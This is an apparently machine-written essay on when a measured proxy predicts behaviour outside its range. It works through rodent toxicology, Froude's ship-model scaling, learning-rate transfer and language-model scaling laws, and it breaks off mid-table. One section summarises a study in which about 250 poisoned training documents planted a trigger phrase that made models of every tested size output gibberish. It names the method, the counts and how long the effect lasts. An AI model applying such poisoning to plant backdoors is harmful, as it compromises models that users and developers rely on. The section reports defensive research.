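# When a proxy measured in one range can predict behaviour in another

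## What extrapolating from a proxy means

Mercury shrinks steadily as it cools, so the height of the column in a mercury thermometer is a good proxy for temperature. At about −39 °C the mercury freezes and suddenly shrinks much further, so the reading on the scale is far lower than the true temperature.

Extrapolating means using measurements from one set of conditions to predict what happens in another. People do it when the thing they care about is too big, expensive, dangerous or far off to measure directly. Toxicologists give rats doses they cannot give people, and AI developers train small models before they pay for a large one.

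The *proxy* is the quantity someone measures in place of the one that matters, here the height of the column. The *target* is the quantity, system or conditions the prediction is about, here the temperature on a very cold night. The *measured range* is the span of values over which someone has estimated the relation between proxy and target. A prediction inside that range is an *interpolation*, and one outside it is an *extrapolation*. A *regime* is a range of conditions within which the same causes dominate. For example, mercury is liquid in one regime and solid in another.

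The regime depends on how the world works, not on which range people happened to measure. Suppose a maker checks a mercury thermometer between 0 and 100 °C. Readings taken at true temperatures of −30 °C and −45 °C are both extrapolations, but the first is good and the second is worthless, because mercury freezes at −39 °C. The maker can't learn this from the data between 0 and 100 °C, which would look the same if mercury froze at −200 °C.

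### Three gaps

The word covers at least three different jumps, and evidence that one of them is safe is not evidence about the others.

Extrapolating from a proxy can involve three kinds of gap. The simplest is the range gap, where the prediction goes further along the same variable, such as to a colder night, a lower dose or a bigger ship. The system gap is between one system or population and another, such as rats and humans. The outcome gap is between the proxy and the thing it stands for, as when a drug trial counts irregular heartbeats instead of deaths. In medicine, this kind of proxy is called a surrogate endpoint.

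One study can face several gaps at once. Gold, Manley and Ames (1992), in *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species*, point out that extrapolating from a rodent cancer test involves both a system gap, from short-lived rodents to long-lived humans, and a range gap, from near-toxic doses to the low exposures people get. They also report that among rats, mice and hamsters in similar experiments, a chemical that causes cancer in one species causes it in a second about 75% of the time. Since prediction from one rodent to another fails about a quarter of the time, it would be odd to assume that prediction from rodents to humans is more reliable.

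The system gap can be social rather than biological. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) describes a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. Independent reviewers found little or no effect from a similar programme in Bangladesh. The children's bodies presumably worked the same way in both places, but the households worked differently. In rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, mothers-in-law often ran the women's side of the household, and food meant for mothers and children often replaced what other members of the family would have eaten.

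Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, separates three levels at which two populations can differ. Suppose smaller school classes work better where teachers are good. The new district may have worse teachers, and an analyst who knows the distribution of teacher quality there can correct for it. Teacher quality may also matter more, or less, in the new district than in the old one. Or some causal path may be missing altogether. The correction for worse teachers works only if the two deeper differences are absent, and an analyst can't tell from data on teacher quality whether they are.

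Some object to using "extrapolation" this broadly. *The concept of "extrapolation" from animals to humans* reserves the word for the mathematical extension of a dose-response curve, and treats an animal experiment as a test of a hypothesis about mammals. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, complains that standard definitions don't distinguish between generalising from a sample to the larger population it came from and generalising to a population nobody sampled. Both complaints are fair, but the broad usage is too well established to drop, so the practical remedy is to say which gap a given prediction has to cross.

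### Why a good fit inside the range is not enough

The range gap poses a purely arithmetic problem. In an invented example, a quantity y is exactly 1, 2 and 3 when measured at x = 1, 2 and 3. The line y = x fits these points perfectly and predicts y = 10 at x = 10.

Now take the curve

y = x + 0.01 (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

The added term is zero at each of the three measured points, so this curve also fits them perfectly. Between x = 1 and x = 3 it stays within 0.004 of the line, so extra measurements in that range would not distinguish the two unless they were extremely precise. At x = 10 the curve gives 15.04. With −0.01 in place of 0.01, it gives 4.96. Other multipliers can produce any prediction at x = 10, and the curve still fits all three measured points perfectly.

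The same method works for any number of points. Adding data inside the range reduces the possible disagreement there but places no limit on disagreement outside it.

A model that fits better in the measured range can also predict worse outside it. Near zero, the sine of x (in radians) is almost equal to x, and x − x³/6 is a far closer match. At x = 0.2, the line is off by 0.7% and the cubic by about 0.001%. At x = 6, the true value is −0.28, but the line gives 6 and the cubic gives −30. Anyone who chose between them near zero by comparing their *residuals*, the differences between the observed values and the fitted ones, would have chosen the cubic, which is much less accurate at x = 6.

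### Facts license the jump

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argues that no universal rule, such as "prefer the simplest curve" or "assume nature is uniform", can justify a prediction outside the measured range.

Norton begins with two inferences of the same form. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, therefore all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, therefore all samples of wax do. Chemists routinely rely on the bismuth inference, but the wax inference could easily fail. This is because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton calls a fact that justifies an induction in this way its *material postulate*. He says "generally" because some elements, such as sulphur, come in different forms with different melting points.

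Restricting the rule to things that form a uniform kind doesn't fix it, because "uniform" then has to be defined. If the definition mentions elements and hydrocarbons, the rule is no longer universal. Otherwise "uniform" just means "the sort of thing for which the rule works", which makes the rule circular. This is why Norton says, "All induction is local."

He applies the same reasoning to curves. When a line and a quadratic fit the points about equally well, most people choose the line because it is simpler. But which curve is simpler depends on the variables, since any smooth rising curve becomes a straight line if one axis is rescaled suitably. People who study growth use exponentials and people who study cycles use sines, although both have infinitely many terms when written as polynomials. They are right to do so because they already believe something about the causes at work. On this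 account, the preference for simplicity is a belief about the domain and is only as justified as that belief.

The licensing facts may themselves rest on induction, since chemists presumably learned by induction that elements are uniform. Norton argues that this regress damages his account less than Hume's problem, of how any induction can be justified, damages universal rules. A forecaster can leave that dispute open and still use Norton's account, which requires them to name the fact that justifies extending a prediction beyond the data, and then check it. One such fact is that the mercury is still liquid, which a forecaster can check by looking at a dish of mercury left out in the cold.

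Norton adds that the facts justify an induction whether or not the scientist is aware of them. That may well be true, but facts that someone doesn't know can't help them decide whether to trust a number.

### The extrapolator's circle

The fact is much harder to check when extrapolating from one system to another, because it concerns the target system, which nobody can study properly. The philosopher Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) centres on this difficulty. One option he considers is simple induction, which assumes that what holds in the studied system also holds in the target unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott points out that ignorance perversely makes this inference easier, because people who know less about the two systems have fewer reasons to doubt it.

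The alternative is to require evidence that the two systems are alike in the ways that matter. Steel identifies a problem with this requirement, which he calls the *extrapolator's circle*. To know that rats are a good guide to how a chemical affects humans, one seems to need to know already how it affects humans, which would make studying the rats unnecessary.

Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the system they can study, step by step from cause to effect. Then they compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ and where a difference would change the result. Khosrowi explains the logic with a chain in which the cause C acts on the outcome Y through a series of stages, and every influence has to pass through the last one, E, which Steel calls a bottleneck. If a change in C shows up at E in the target,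 then any differences between the two systems in the stages from C to E did not block it, so researchers don't need to examine those stages one by one.

The worked example is aflatoxin, a family of poisons that moulds produce on stored food. Aflatoxin causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and the question is whether humans respond like rats or like mice. People with more exposure got more liver cancer, but many of them also carried hepatitis B, another major cause of the disease. An experiment on people would settle the question, but it would be unethical.

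The way a body processes a compound often decides whether it causes cancer, so researchers compared how rats, mice and humans metabolise aflatoxin. In the first phase of metabolism, all three convert it into the same product, and although mice do so somewhat faster, this phase reveals no useful difference. In the second phase, mice neutralise the product very effectively, but rats and humans do not. In rat liver cells, the remaining product binds to DNA, and the affected cells have unusually high rates of one type of mutation, which researchers also found in cultures of human cells and of bacteria. Steel concludes that the rat is the better guide to the effect in humans. Researchers could not have chosen between rats and mice by relatedness alone, because the two are close relatives of each other.

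Steel's formal version, as Russo summarises it, supports the conclusion that aflatoxin raises cancer risk in at least some humans, but does not give the size of the increase. Wilde and Parkkinen (2019), in *Extrapolation and the Russo–Williamson thesis*, stress that a precise claim about the size of a risk needs a closer match between mechanisms than a claim that the risk exists. Trott draws one rough quantitative hint from Steel's account. Human cells showed more of the DNA damage than rat cells, so the rat result might be a lower bound for humans. But the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in rats, as Trott also notes, and that difference alone could produce the gap.

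Howick and colleagues do not think Steel has escaped the circle. He cites a study that included humans to show that the first phase is similar, and he needs human data again to show the same for the second. They say the rodent studies are redundant once the human studies exist. They also observe that the human evidence on the second phase came from blood samples in a laboratory and involved no clinical outcomes.

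These two objections are in tension. If the human work was only laboratory work on blood, it did not show that aflatoxin causes cancer in people, and the evidence that it leads to tumours still came from the rats. Extrapolating from a proxy is meant for cases like this, where the target is only partly known.

Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that it is hard to know whether you have found the right bottleneck and whether the cause has a second route around it. Howick and colleagues list drugs, including thalidomide, that had effects nobody had traced. A comparison of stages can only cover the stages someone thought of. They accept that mechanisms are useful for warnings. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed a significant number of elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people have weaker livers, so doctors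 had grounds for suspicion before anyone died.

Regulators and expert bodies still extrapolate in this way. Wilde and Parkkinen report that the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed benzo[a]pyrene, a product of incomplete burning found in tobacco smoke and coal tar, as carcinogenic to humans without sufficient evidence from studies of human cancer. The agency relied on consistent evidence about the mechanism and on tumours in mice, rats, guinea pigs, hamsters, rabbits, monkeys, newts and ducks. That seems reasonable, because a mechanism that operates in animals as different as ducks and monkeys already holds across many differences between systems.

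Khosrowi raises a different limit, which is the most serious one for forecasting. In the aflatoxin case, both the exposure and the cancers already existed in humans, and the question was whether the exposure had caused the cancers. He calls this *attributive* extrapolation. *Predictive* extrapolation asks what will happen when someone does something for the first time. Suppose free bed nets cut malaria in one region, and officials want to know whether they will do the same in another where nobody has ever handed them out. People might hang the nets over their beds or fish with them. Statistics from the new region cannot show which, because there are no nets there and so no variation to analyse. Officials can test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents what they would do with a free net, which is useful evidence but will not give the size of the effect.

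### The same problem with AI models

A developer about to train the largest model yet is in the same position as those officials, because the model does not exist until someone pays to train it.

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Training adjusts the numbers inside it, called *parameters*, to improve its predictions. *Model size* is the number of parameters, and *training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, on a huge body of general text. *Pretraining loss* is the model's average error in predicting the next piece, so lower is better. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks, and a *benchmark score* is the model's performance on it.

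A *scaling law* is a fitted formula for how the loss, or some other result, changes with model size, data or training compute. Research groups led by Jared Kaplan and Jordan Hoffmann found that the loss follows a power law in the size of the model and of its training set. In the simplest power law, each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by the same fraction, so the graph is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Norton's question about which variables make a line simple therefore applies here.

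All three gaps occur in predictions about language models. Using small models to predict how a large one will behave involves a range gap. Changing the mix of training text creates a system gap. Using the loss to predict a benchmark score, or anything a user would notice, involves an outcome gap.

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, sort out the ways such research can go wrong. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model of this kind.) They treat each research question as a question about cause and effect. Let ψ be the training recipe, meaning everything the developer controls, from the architecture to the data. Let a be some change to it, and y the result of interest. The effect of the change is

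τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

the average result with the change minus the average result without it, for that recipe. The ideal experiment would train the full-size model many times both ways. Nobody can afford that, so every affordable substitute brings in an assumption, and they group the assumptions under four kinds of validity borrowed from the social sciences.

Suppose the question is whether extra mathematical text makes a 90-billion-parameter model reason better. *Statistical validity* means that the measured difference is more than luck, given how few models were trained. *Internal validity* means that the extra text caused the difference. This would be in doubt if someone only compared published models, since newer models differ from older ones in many other ways. *External validity* means that an effect found in a 1-billion-parameter model also holds for the recipe used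 to train the 90-billion-parameter model. *Construct validity* means that the experiment addresses the original question. It may not if the team measured the loss but cared about reasoning, or added the mathematics in a short final round of training but cared about pretraining.

External validity therefore covers the range gap and the system gap, and construct validity covers the outcome gap. External validity is the weak point of controlled experiments on small models. These experiments do well on the other two kinds of validity, because small models take little enough compute to train repeatedly and the team decides which ones get the extra text.

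When a team keeps the full-size model but substitutes an easier treatment or measurement, the weak point becomes construct validity, meaning whether the substitute represents what it replaces. In privacy research, for example, researchers often estimate how much a model memorises from pretraining by training a finished model on the sensitive text for several passes. Pretraining typically uses each text once, and models tend to forget text from early in training, so König and colleagues conclude that these experiments overstate the leakage.

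The record on external validity is mixed. The developers of the 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model accurately predicted its performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Such successes are common for pretraining loss. But several groups have found that a scaling law for model and dataset size holds only while the composition of the training text stays the same. In Khosrowi's terms, the law may keep its form while its parameters change. Conclusions from small models about which data to use can also fail when other training settings change. And some abilities appear only above a certain size, so they can't be measured in smaller models.

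König and colleagues conclude that experiments on small models alone cannot establish that their results carry over to large ones, so someone has to run additional experiments at a larger scale. The curves through three points illustrate this, since a thousand more small models would only make the curve more precise in the range already measured. As König and colleagues read it, saying "there is a scaling law" usually means claiming that the results carry over, and that claim needs its own evidence.

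Their formal condition is stricter than necessary. It requires a change to have the same effect in the small and the large recipe, but a scaling law can also work when the effect varies with size, provided the formula describes that variation correctly. For instance, the best learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) usually falls as models grow, and a developer who knows how fast it falls can predict the best rate for a larger model.

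The extrapolator's circle arises here too. Training the large model would settle whether small models predict its behaviour, but it would also make the prediction unnecessary. The ways out that König and colleagues mention are partial, as Steel's was. Earlier large runs show which results have carried over before, and pretraining loss has carried over much more reliably than most other outcomes. Theory can sometimes explain why a relation should persist as models grow. Both supply facts of the kind Norton asks for, but these facts concern particular quantities under particular training recipes, so a developer who changes the recipe has to check them again.

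## Stating the prediction and finding what stays the same across scales

Before checking the facts behind a prediction, we have to write it down in a form that could turn out false. One such prediction is "At 10 m/s in calm water the ship will meet a resistance of 341 kilonewtons, give or take 5%", because a trial might measure 400 kilonewtons. "The tank tests were encouraging" is no use, because it is compatible with any ship.

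The forecaster first states the proxy, the target, the measured range and the *extrapolation distance*, which is how far the target lies outside the measured range, usually given as a multiple or in factors of ten. The forecaster then writes down the error the user can tolerate and everything that has to stay the same for the prediction to hold. The table lists these items for two invented cases, which the rest of the section works out. In the second case, *width* is the number of units in each layer of a network and *depth* is the number of layers.

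| | Ship | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Resistance of a 4 m model towed in a tank | Best learning rate for narrow networks |
| Target | Resistance of a 100 m ship at 10 m/s | Best learning rate at a width of 8,192 |
| Measured range | Model speeds of 1.2 to 2.4 m/s | Widths of 256 to 1,024 |
| Extrapolation distance | 25 times in length | 8 times in width |
| Prediction | 341 kilonewtons | 0.000125 |
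| Tolerated error | 5% | A loss within 0.01 of the best achievable by changing the rate |
| Assumed unchanged | Hull shape, smooth surface, calm deep water, turbulent flow along the hull | Depth, training text, length of training, amount of text per training step |

The tolerated error depends on the decision. If the shipyard plans to buy an engine with 5% of its power to spare, a 4% error is harmless, but an 8% error means a slow ship. The shipyard has to write down the tolerated error before the measurement, because people easily convince themselves afterwards that the error they got is acceptable.

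People tend to list too few of their assumptions. A false assumption can make the prediction fail even if all the measurements are perfect. In the full-scale ship trials described below, the assumption of a smooth surface caused trouble.

The extrapolation distance depends on the variable used to measure it. The ship is 25 times as long as the model, 5 times as fast and, since weight scales with the cube of length, 15,625 times as heavy. But speed divided by the square root of length is the same for both, so the distance in that variable is zero. Finding this combination made ship models useful for predicting how full-size ships behave.

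### Froude's ship models

In the early 1860s, shipbuilders often installed the wrong engine power because nobody had a reliable way to estimate how much a hull would need, according to Molland and Wilson in *The Development of Hydrodynamics*. They could tow a small model, but the results didn't scale up. The English engineer William Froude therefore built the same hulls in several sizes. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry *One of four original Swan and Raven models* describes pairs of hulls 3, 6 and 12 feet long, which he compared to find the rule connecting the sizes.

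He noticed that hulls of the same shape make the same pattern of waves when their speeds are in proportion to the square root of their lengths. The modern form of this rule uses the *Froude number*,

Fr = V / √(gL),

where V is the speed, L the length and g the acceleration due to gravity. For the 100 m ship at 10 m/s it is 10 / √(9.81 × 100) = 0.32. For the 4 m model at 2 m/s it is 2 / √(9.81 × 4), which is also 0.32.

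A ship makes waves that keep pace with it, and in deep water a wave moving at speed V has a length of 2πV²/g. The ratio of this wavelength to the hull's length is 2πFr², where Fr is the Froude number. At a Froude number of 0.32, each wave is 0.64 times as long as the hull, which is 64 m for the ship and 2.6 m for the model. Because the ratio is the same for both, the crests and troughs fall at the same relative positions along the two hulls.

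The Froude number is *dimensionless*, meaning that the units cancel and it comes out the same in metres or feet. Units are a human convention, so any correct physical relation can be rewritten in terms of dimensionless numbers. Naval architects do this for resistance by dividing it by the density of the water ρ, the wetted area of the hull S and the square of the speed:

C_T = R / (½ρSV²).

Two systems are *similar* when all the dimensionless numbers that matter are equal, and then their resistance coefficients C_T are equal too.

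Unfortunately a ship has a second number that matters. Gravity governs the waves, but viscosity governs the friction between hull and water, and its strength relative to the motion depends on the *Reynolds number*,

Re = VL / ν,

where ν, the kinematic viscosity, is about 10⁻⁶ m²/s for water. The ship's Reynolds number is 1 billion and the model's is 8 million, a difference of 125 times. To match it, the crew would have to tow the model at 250 m/s, which would ruin the Froude number, or else fill the tank with a liquid 125 times less viscous than water. As Terziev (2022), in *Scale effects and full scale ship hydrodynamics*, notes, anyone who shrinks a hull has to accept a mismatch in one number or the other.

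Froude's way out was to split the resistance. One part is friction. He treated the rest, which is mostly the work of making waves, as depending on the Froude number alone. In coefficients:

C_T = C_F(Re) + C_R(Fr).

The model supplies only the second term, so Froude measured the first, friction, separately, as he reported to the Admiralty in *Experiments for the Determination of the Frictional Resistance of Water*. He towed planks, which make very small waves, and varied their length and surface.

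Splitting C_T into a function of Re plus a function of Fr is an extra assumption. For hulls of the same shape and smoothness, dimensional analysis implies only that C_T is some function of Fr and Re, which needn't be a sum of this kind. Froude's method works to the extent that friction and waves don't affect each other.

### The calculation

The friction term now usually comes from a formula that the International Towing Tank Conference, the body that standardises these tests, adopted in 1957. It appears in ITTC's *Resistance tests* as

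C_F = 0.075 / (log₁₀ Re − 2)².

For the model, log₁₀ of 8 million is 6.903, so C_F = 0.075 / 4.903² = 0.00312. For the ship, log₁₀ of 1 billion is 9, so C_F = 0.075 / 7² = 0.00153. Relative to its size and speed, the model has about twice as much friction as the ship.

Suppose the crew measure a total of 32 newtons on the model, which has 3.2 m² of wetted surface. The ship has 25² times as much wetted surface, or 2,000 m². The table uses the same water for both to keep the arithmetic simple, although real tanks hold fresh water and most ships sail in salt water.

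| | Model | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| Froude number | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Reynolds number | 8 million | 1 billion |
| Friction coefficient, from the formula | 0.00312 | 0.00153 |
| Friction | 20 N | 153 kN |
| Remaining coefficient, from the model | 0.00188 | 0.00188 |
| Remaining resistance | 12 N | 188 kN |
| Total | 32 N | 341 kN |

Someone who skipped the split would reason that at equal Froude numbers the square of the speed grows 25 times and the area 625 times, so the force grows 15,625 times, to 500 kilonewtons. This is 47% too high. The error comes entirely from scaling friction by the rule for waves, not from the measurement or the choice of speed.

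The split also means that the forecaster extrapolates only the friction, using a formula supported by a great deal of other evidence. The wave forecast is an interpolation, because model speeds of 1.2 to 2.4 m/s correspond to Froude numbers of 0.19 to 0.38, and the ship's Froude number is 0.32.

Hulls are not planks, and water speeds up and slows down as it goes round them. The modern method allows for this by multiplying the friction coefficient by 1 + k, where k is a *form factor* for the hull. The prediction then becomes

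C_T(ship) = C_T(model) − (1 + k) × [C_F(model) − C_F(ship)].

With an invented k of 0.15, the ship's resistance falls 7%, from 341 to 317 kilonewtons. That is more than the tolerated error, and it comes from a constant missing from the written claim above. The method works as intended only if k is the same for model and ship. Korkmaz, Werner and Bensow report that several groups, using models of one hull in different sizes, have found that k changes with scale. So the two parts of the resistance interfere somewhat.

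ITTC explicitly limits its procedure to conventional ships that push through the water instead of skimming over it. It uses a separate procedure for fast craft, which covers designs with Froude numbers above 0.45.

### What the full-scale trials showed

Froude's proposal was poorly received until he tested it on a ship. In 1874 a larger vessel towed HMS Greyhound from a boom extending to one side, while Froude's team measured the pull. Molland and Wilson describe the agreement with the model predictions as substantial, and this agreement won the method general acceptance. However, Lopes, Eslamdoost and colleagues (2025), in *Resistance prediction using CFD at model- and full-scale and comparison with measurements*, mention discrepancies that people at the time attributed to Greyhound's roughened hull.

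That explanation is plausible, but roughness is easy to blame because it could be used to explain almost any excess. Towing also causes problems because the ship in front disturbs the water.

British researchers removed that problem in the 1950s with the Lucy Ashton, a 58 m paddle steamer from 1888. They took off the paddle wheels, cleaned the hull and bolted four Rolls-Royce jet engines above it, so that nothing in the water pushed or pulled the ship. They tried four surface finishes and also tested six models between about 2.7 and 9.1 m long.

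Lopes and colleagues used the measurements from the six models to predict the ship's resistance with the method that the ITTC adopted in 1978, which adds standard allowances for hull roughness and air resistance. The prediction was around 32% above the resistance measured on the ship. Without the allowances, it was 3.9% below. They warn that the second comparison isn't fair, because the real hull was somewhat rough and the calculation assumed a smooth one. A smooth-hull prediction ought to be low, though, as this one was. The first comparison may not be quite fair either, since the researchers in the 1950s had already corrected the ship's figures for wind and air.

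The allowances added about 0.00068 to the resistance coefficient, which in the invented example would be 68 kilonewtons on top of 341. Designers worry a good deal about how well a model represents the waves, but in this test a standard correction for paint and air changed the answer by more than a third. The test was also run at a Froude number of 0.17, where waves are a smaller part of the resistance, so it is better evidence about friction than about Froude's rule.

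Computer simulations of the full-size ship erred in the opposite direction. Those by Lopes and colleagues predicted too little resistance at every speed. The result matched the trial well when they added realistic roughness and let the hull rise, sink and tilt as a real ship does, but they did this at only one speed. *A summary of the Lucy Ashton resistance prediction workshop* (2026) describes a blind exercise with forty participants, whose simulations also predicted less resistance than the trial measured. The participants probably left out the same things, so their agreement is weak evidence that their predictions are accurate.

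Friction caused a subtler problem for decades. The flow along a full-size hull is turbulent, but along a small, slow model some of it can be *laminar*, moving in smooth layers with less drag. This is a change of regime, like mercury freezing. Molland and Wilson recount that in 1937 Lackenby replotted Froude's own friction data against the Reynolds number and found that some of it came from laminar and half-turbulent flow. Froude had not related his friction values to that number, and as ships grew larger and faster, the errors in predicted power became significant.

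The first part of the remedy, from about the late 1940s, was for test tanks to make the flow over all their models turbulent, so that model and ship were in the same regime. The second was the 1957 formula, which was written in terms of the variable that governs friction. Comparative process tracing would have led to both steps, but only for someone who already suspected that the flow differed between model and ship.

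### The learning rate of a wider network

AI developers have no theory of neural networks as well established as the physics of water that shipbuilders can look up, although a similar argument works for at least one quantity, the learning rate.

Take a single unit that adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a parameter called a weight:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel and the typical size of the sum grows only as √n. Developers compensate by starting wide networks with smaller weights.

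During training, the n small changes add up instead of cancelling, because each step moves every weight in the direction that pushes y the desired way. Adam, a widely used method for adjusting weights, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, regardless of the size of the error signal, so the change in y is proportional to η × n. At the same learning rate, each step changes y eight times as much in a layer eight times as wide, and a rate that suited the narrow network can make training fail in the wide one.

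The quantity to hold constant is therefore ηn. In the invented case from the first table, suppose the best rate at a width of 1,024 is 0.001. Then ηn is 1.024, so at a width of 8,192 the rate should be 0.001 × 1,024 / 8,192 = 0.000125. Like the Froude number, ηn stays the same as the scale changes, here through an eightfold increase in width.

*Maximal update parametrization*, which Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues developed, builds this correction into each layer of the network. The developer sets one learning rate, and the rules convert it into the right rate for each layer at each width. Under Adam, the first layer's rate stays the same because that layer doesn't get more inputs when the network widens. The last layer needs smaller starting weights as well as an adjusted rate. The method is named for its aim, which is for every layer to learn as much as it can from each step without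 the changes growing out of control as the network widens. A developer can then search for the best rate on small models, provided they are tuned with care, and use it on a large one.

The derivation assumes that only the width changes. In practice, a developer who builds a bigger model usually also makes it deeper, trains it for longer and feeds it more text at each step. Each of these changes can shift the best learning rate, and together they break most of the assumptions listed in the table. The rules also don't transfer settings that guard against overfitting, because the right values depend on the amount of data.

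Extensions add the missing variables one at a time. CompleteP, which Nolan Dey and colleagues published in 2025, handles depth by dividing each layer's contribution by the number of layers. At the end of that year, Bruno Mlodozeniec and colleagues proposed rules that also cover the amount of text per step and the length of training.

Researchers also disagree about why the method works when it does. The argument above assumes that the changes in the weights line up with the inputs. Atli Kosson and colleagues argued in 2025 that they do so only briefly at the start, and that for most of training the steps are kept in proportion by weight decay, a separate setting that steadily pulls weights towards zero. If they are right, a developer who changes the weight decay may lose the constant learning rate without changing anything the original theory mentions. The constancy of ηn is therefore less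 secure than the Froude scaling of waves, which comes from gravity and won't change, because it rests on a description of training that may hold for only part of it.

Even a perfect set of rules would determine only the learning rate. It wouldn't predict how low the loss will go or what the large model will be able to do.

### Count or share

An experiment from October 2025 shows how using the wrong variable can mislead researchers. *Poisoning* a language model means slipping documents into its training text so that it later misbehaves. Researchers had usually described such an attack by the share of the training text that was poisoned, say 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed share requires more documents, and the attack looks less practical as models grow.

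Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the poisoned share of the training data was the right thing to count (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. The poison was meant to make a model write normally until a certain phrase appeared and then produce gibberish, an effect that is harmless and easy to measure.

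The effect appeared at all four model sizes with 250 documents and at none with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the result hardly changed even though their share fell by a factor of about 22.

Suppose a forecaster had run only the smallest model and found that 250 documents were enough. If they assumed that the required share of the training data stayed constant, they would have predicted that the 13-billion-parameter model needed about 5,400 documents. If they assumed that the required number stayed constant, they would have predicted 250. The two forecasts use the same data but differ 22-fold. Someone defending a large model who relied on the first forecast would have wrongly concluded that the model's size protected it.

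More data of the same kind would not have helped that forecaster. In a training set of fixed size, doubling the number of poisoned documents also doubles their share, so any curve that fits one fits the other equally well. Telling the two apart requires varying the amount of clean text while holding the number of poisoned documents fixed. Souly and colleagues did this across the four model sizes, and also within a size, by training the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained each combination from three random starting points, for 72 models in all.

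They found the same pattern with a different effect, a switch from English to German, when they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model. The pattern also held in *fine-tuning*, the shorter training that turns a finished model into an assistant.

The number of poisoned documents is an imperfect predictor. When many poisoned documents arrived in the same training step, the model needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on how many separate steps include such documents, but they haven't established this. Further training on clean text also weakened the effect, at different rates for different mixtures, so the claim "250 documents are enough" needs the condition "at the end of training".

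It also lacks an explanation like the one gravity provides for waves. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution by clean text. If these two effects balance between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, they may not balance at a hundred times that size. The sensible reading is that the share is clearly the wrong variable over this range, and the count is the best candidate so far for larger models.

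### Results on one curve

These cases all suggest checking a variable by plotting results from several scales against it and seeing whether they fall on one curve. If they do, the variable accounts for the difference in scale, at least over the sizes measured. If each size gives its own curve and the curves lie in order of size, the variable leaves out something that depends on size.

Suppose hulls of Froude's three sizes, 3, 6 and 12 feet, all have the invented case's wave coefficient of 0.0019 at a Froude number of 0.32. The 1957 formula gives friction coefficients of about 0.0048, 0.0039 and 0.0032, so the total coefficients are about 0.0067, 0.0058 and 0.0051. Plotting the total coefficient against the Froude number would give three separate curves, with the smallest hull's on top, but subtracting the friction coefficients would leave a single curve.

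Prediction can sometimes still work when models of different sizes give separate curves. In 1927 Telfer proposed towing several models of one hull, each a different size, and extending the trend between them to the full ship without splitting resistance into components. Molland and Wilson consider the method scientifically sound but too expensive for routine work, since each new design needs several models. The prediction also depends entirely on the shape of a fitted curve.

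A match at a single setting proves little, because two different curves can cross. Results from the different sizes should differ by less than the tolerated error over a whole range of the variable, and the sizes should be far enough apart for a disagreement to show. Even then, the agreement is shown only for the sizes tested. The simulated models of the Lucy Ashton span a factor of about six in Reynolds number, and the gap between them and the ship is much larger.

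Lopes and colleagues compared simulations of the six model sizes at the same Froude number. Friction along the hull varied with size and was highest for the smallest model, as expected from the difference in Reynolds number. The wave heights, however, fell almost exactly on one line. They differed only near the stern and in the thin layer of water that the hull drags along, where viscosity matters and matching the Froude number alone shouldn't be enough.

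## Detecting bias at the ends of the measured range

When results from several sizes fall on one curve, a forecaster extends the curve to the target. The measurements at the two ends matter most because they largely determine the slope, and any error in the slope produces a larger forecast error the further the forecaster extends the curve.

The effect of a measurement error on a forecast depends on where in the range the error occurs. Suppose a developer measures the loss at C = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, where C is training compute in arbitrary units, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of C. The least-squares slope is the sum of the four log losses multiplied by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. A target of C = 1,000,000 lies 4.5 factors of ten beyond the middle of the data, so the forecast log loss is the average of the four log losses plus 4.5 times the slope.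 This equals the sum of the four log losses multiplied by −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6. If the measurement at C = 10 is 1% too high, the forecast loss falls by 0.2%. The same error at C = 1,000 raises it by 1.6%, eight times as much.

Unfortunately, measurements tend to be worst at the ends of the range. Many quantities have a floor or a ceiling. On a test with four options per question, a model that answers at random scores about 25%, so weak models bunch together there even if some are better than others. If 2% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores 98%, and strong models bunch together just below that.

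Noise is a problem at the ends because the most extreme measurements are usually the most expensive, so people make few of them. A developer may train fifty small models but only one at the largest affordable size. Selection also causes more bias at the ends. Researchers who time a ten-hour task only when someone finishes it leave out the people who gave up. At the low end of a scaling law, the smallest models may look worse than they should because nobody tuned them properly.

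### A good fit that misses the floor

Text is partly unpredictable, so a language model's loss can't fall below a certain level however large the model is. This level is the *irreducible loss*. In an invented example, it is 1.8 and the true loss is

L = 1.8 + 2.0 C^(−0.15).

A developer who doesn't know about the floor measures the loss at the same four values of C, without any error, and fits a pure power law. The result is L = 3.746 C^(−0.06003).

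| C | True loss | Fitted loss | Residual, as a share of the fitted loss |
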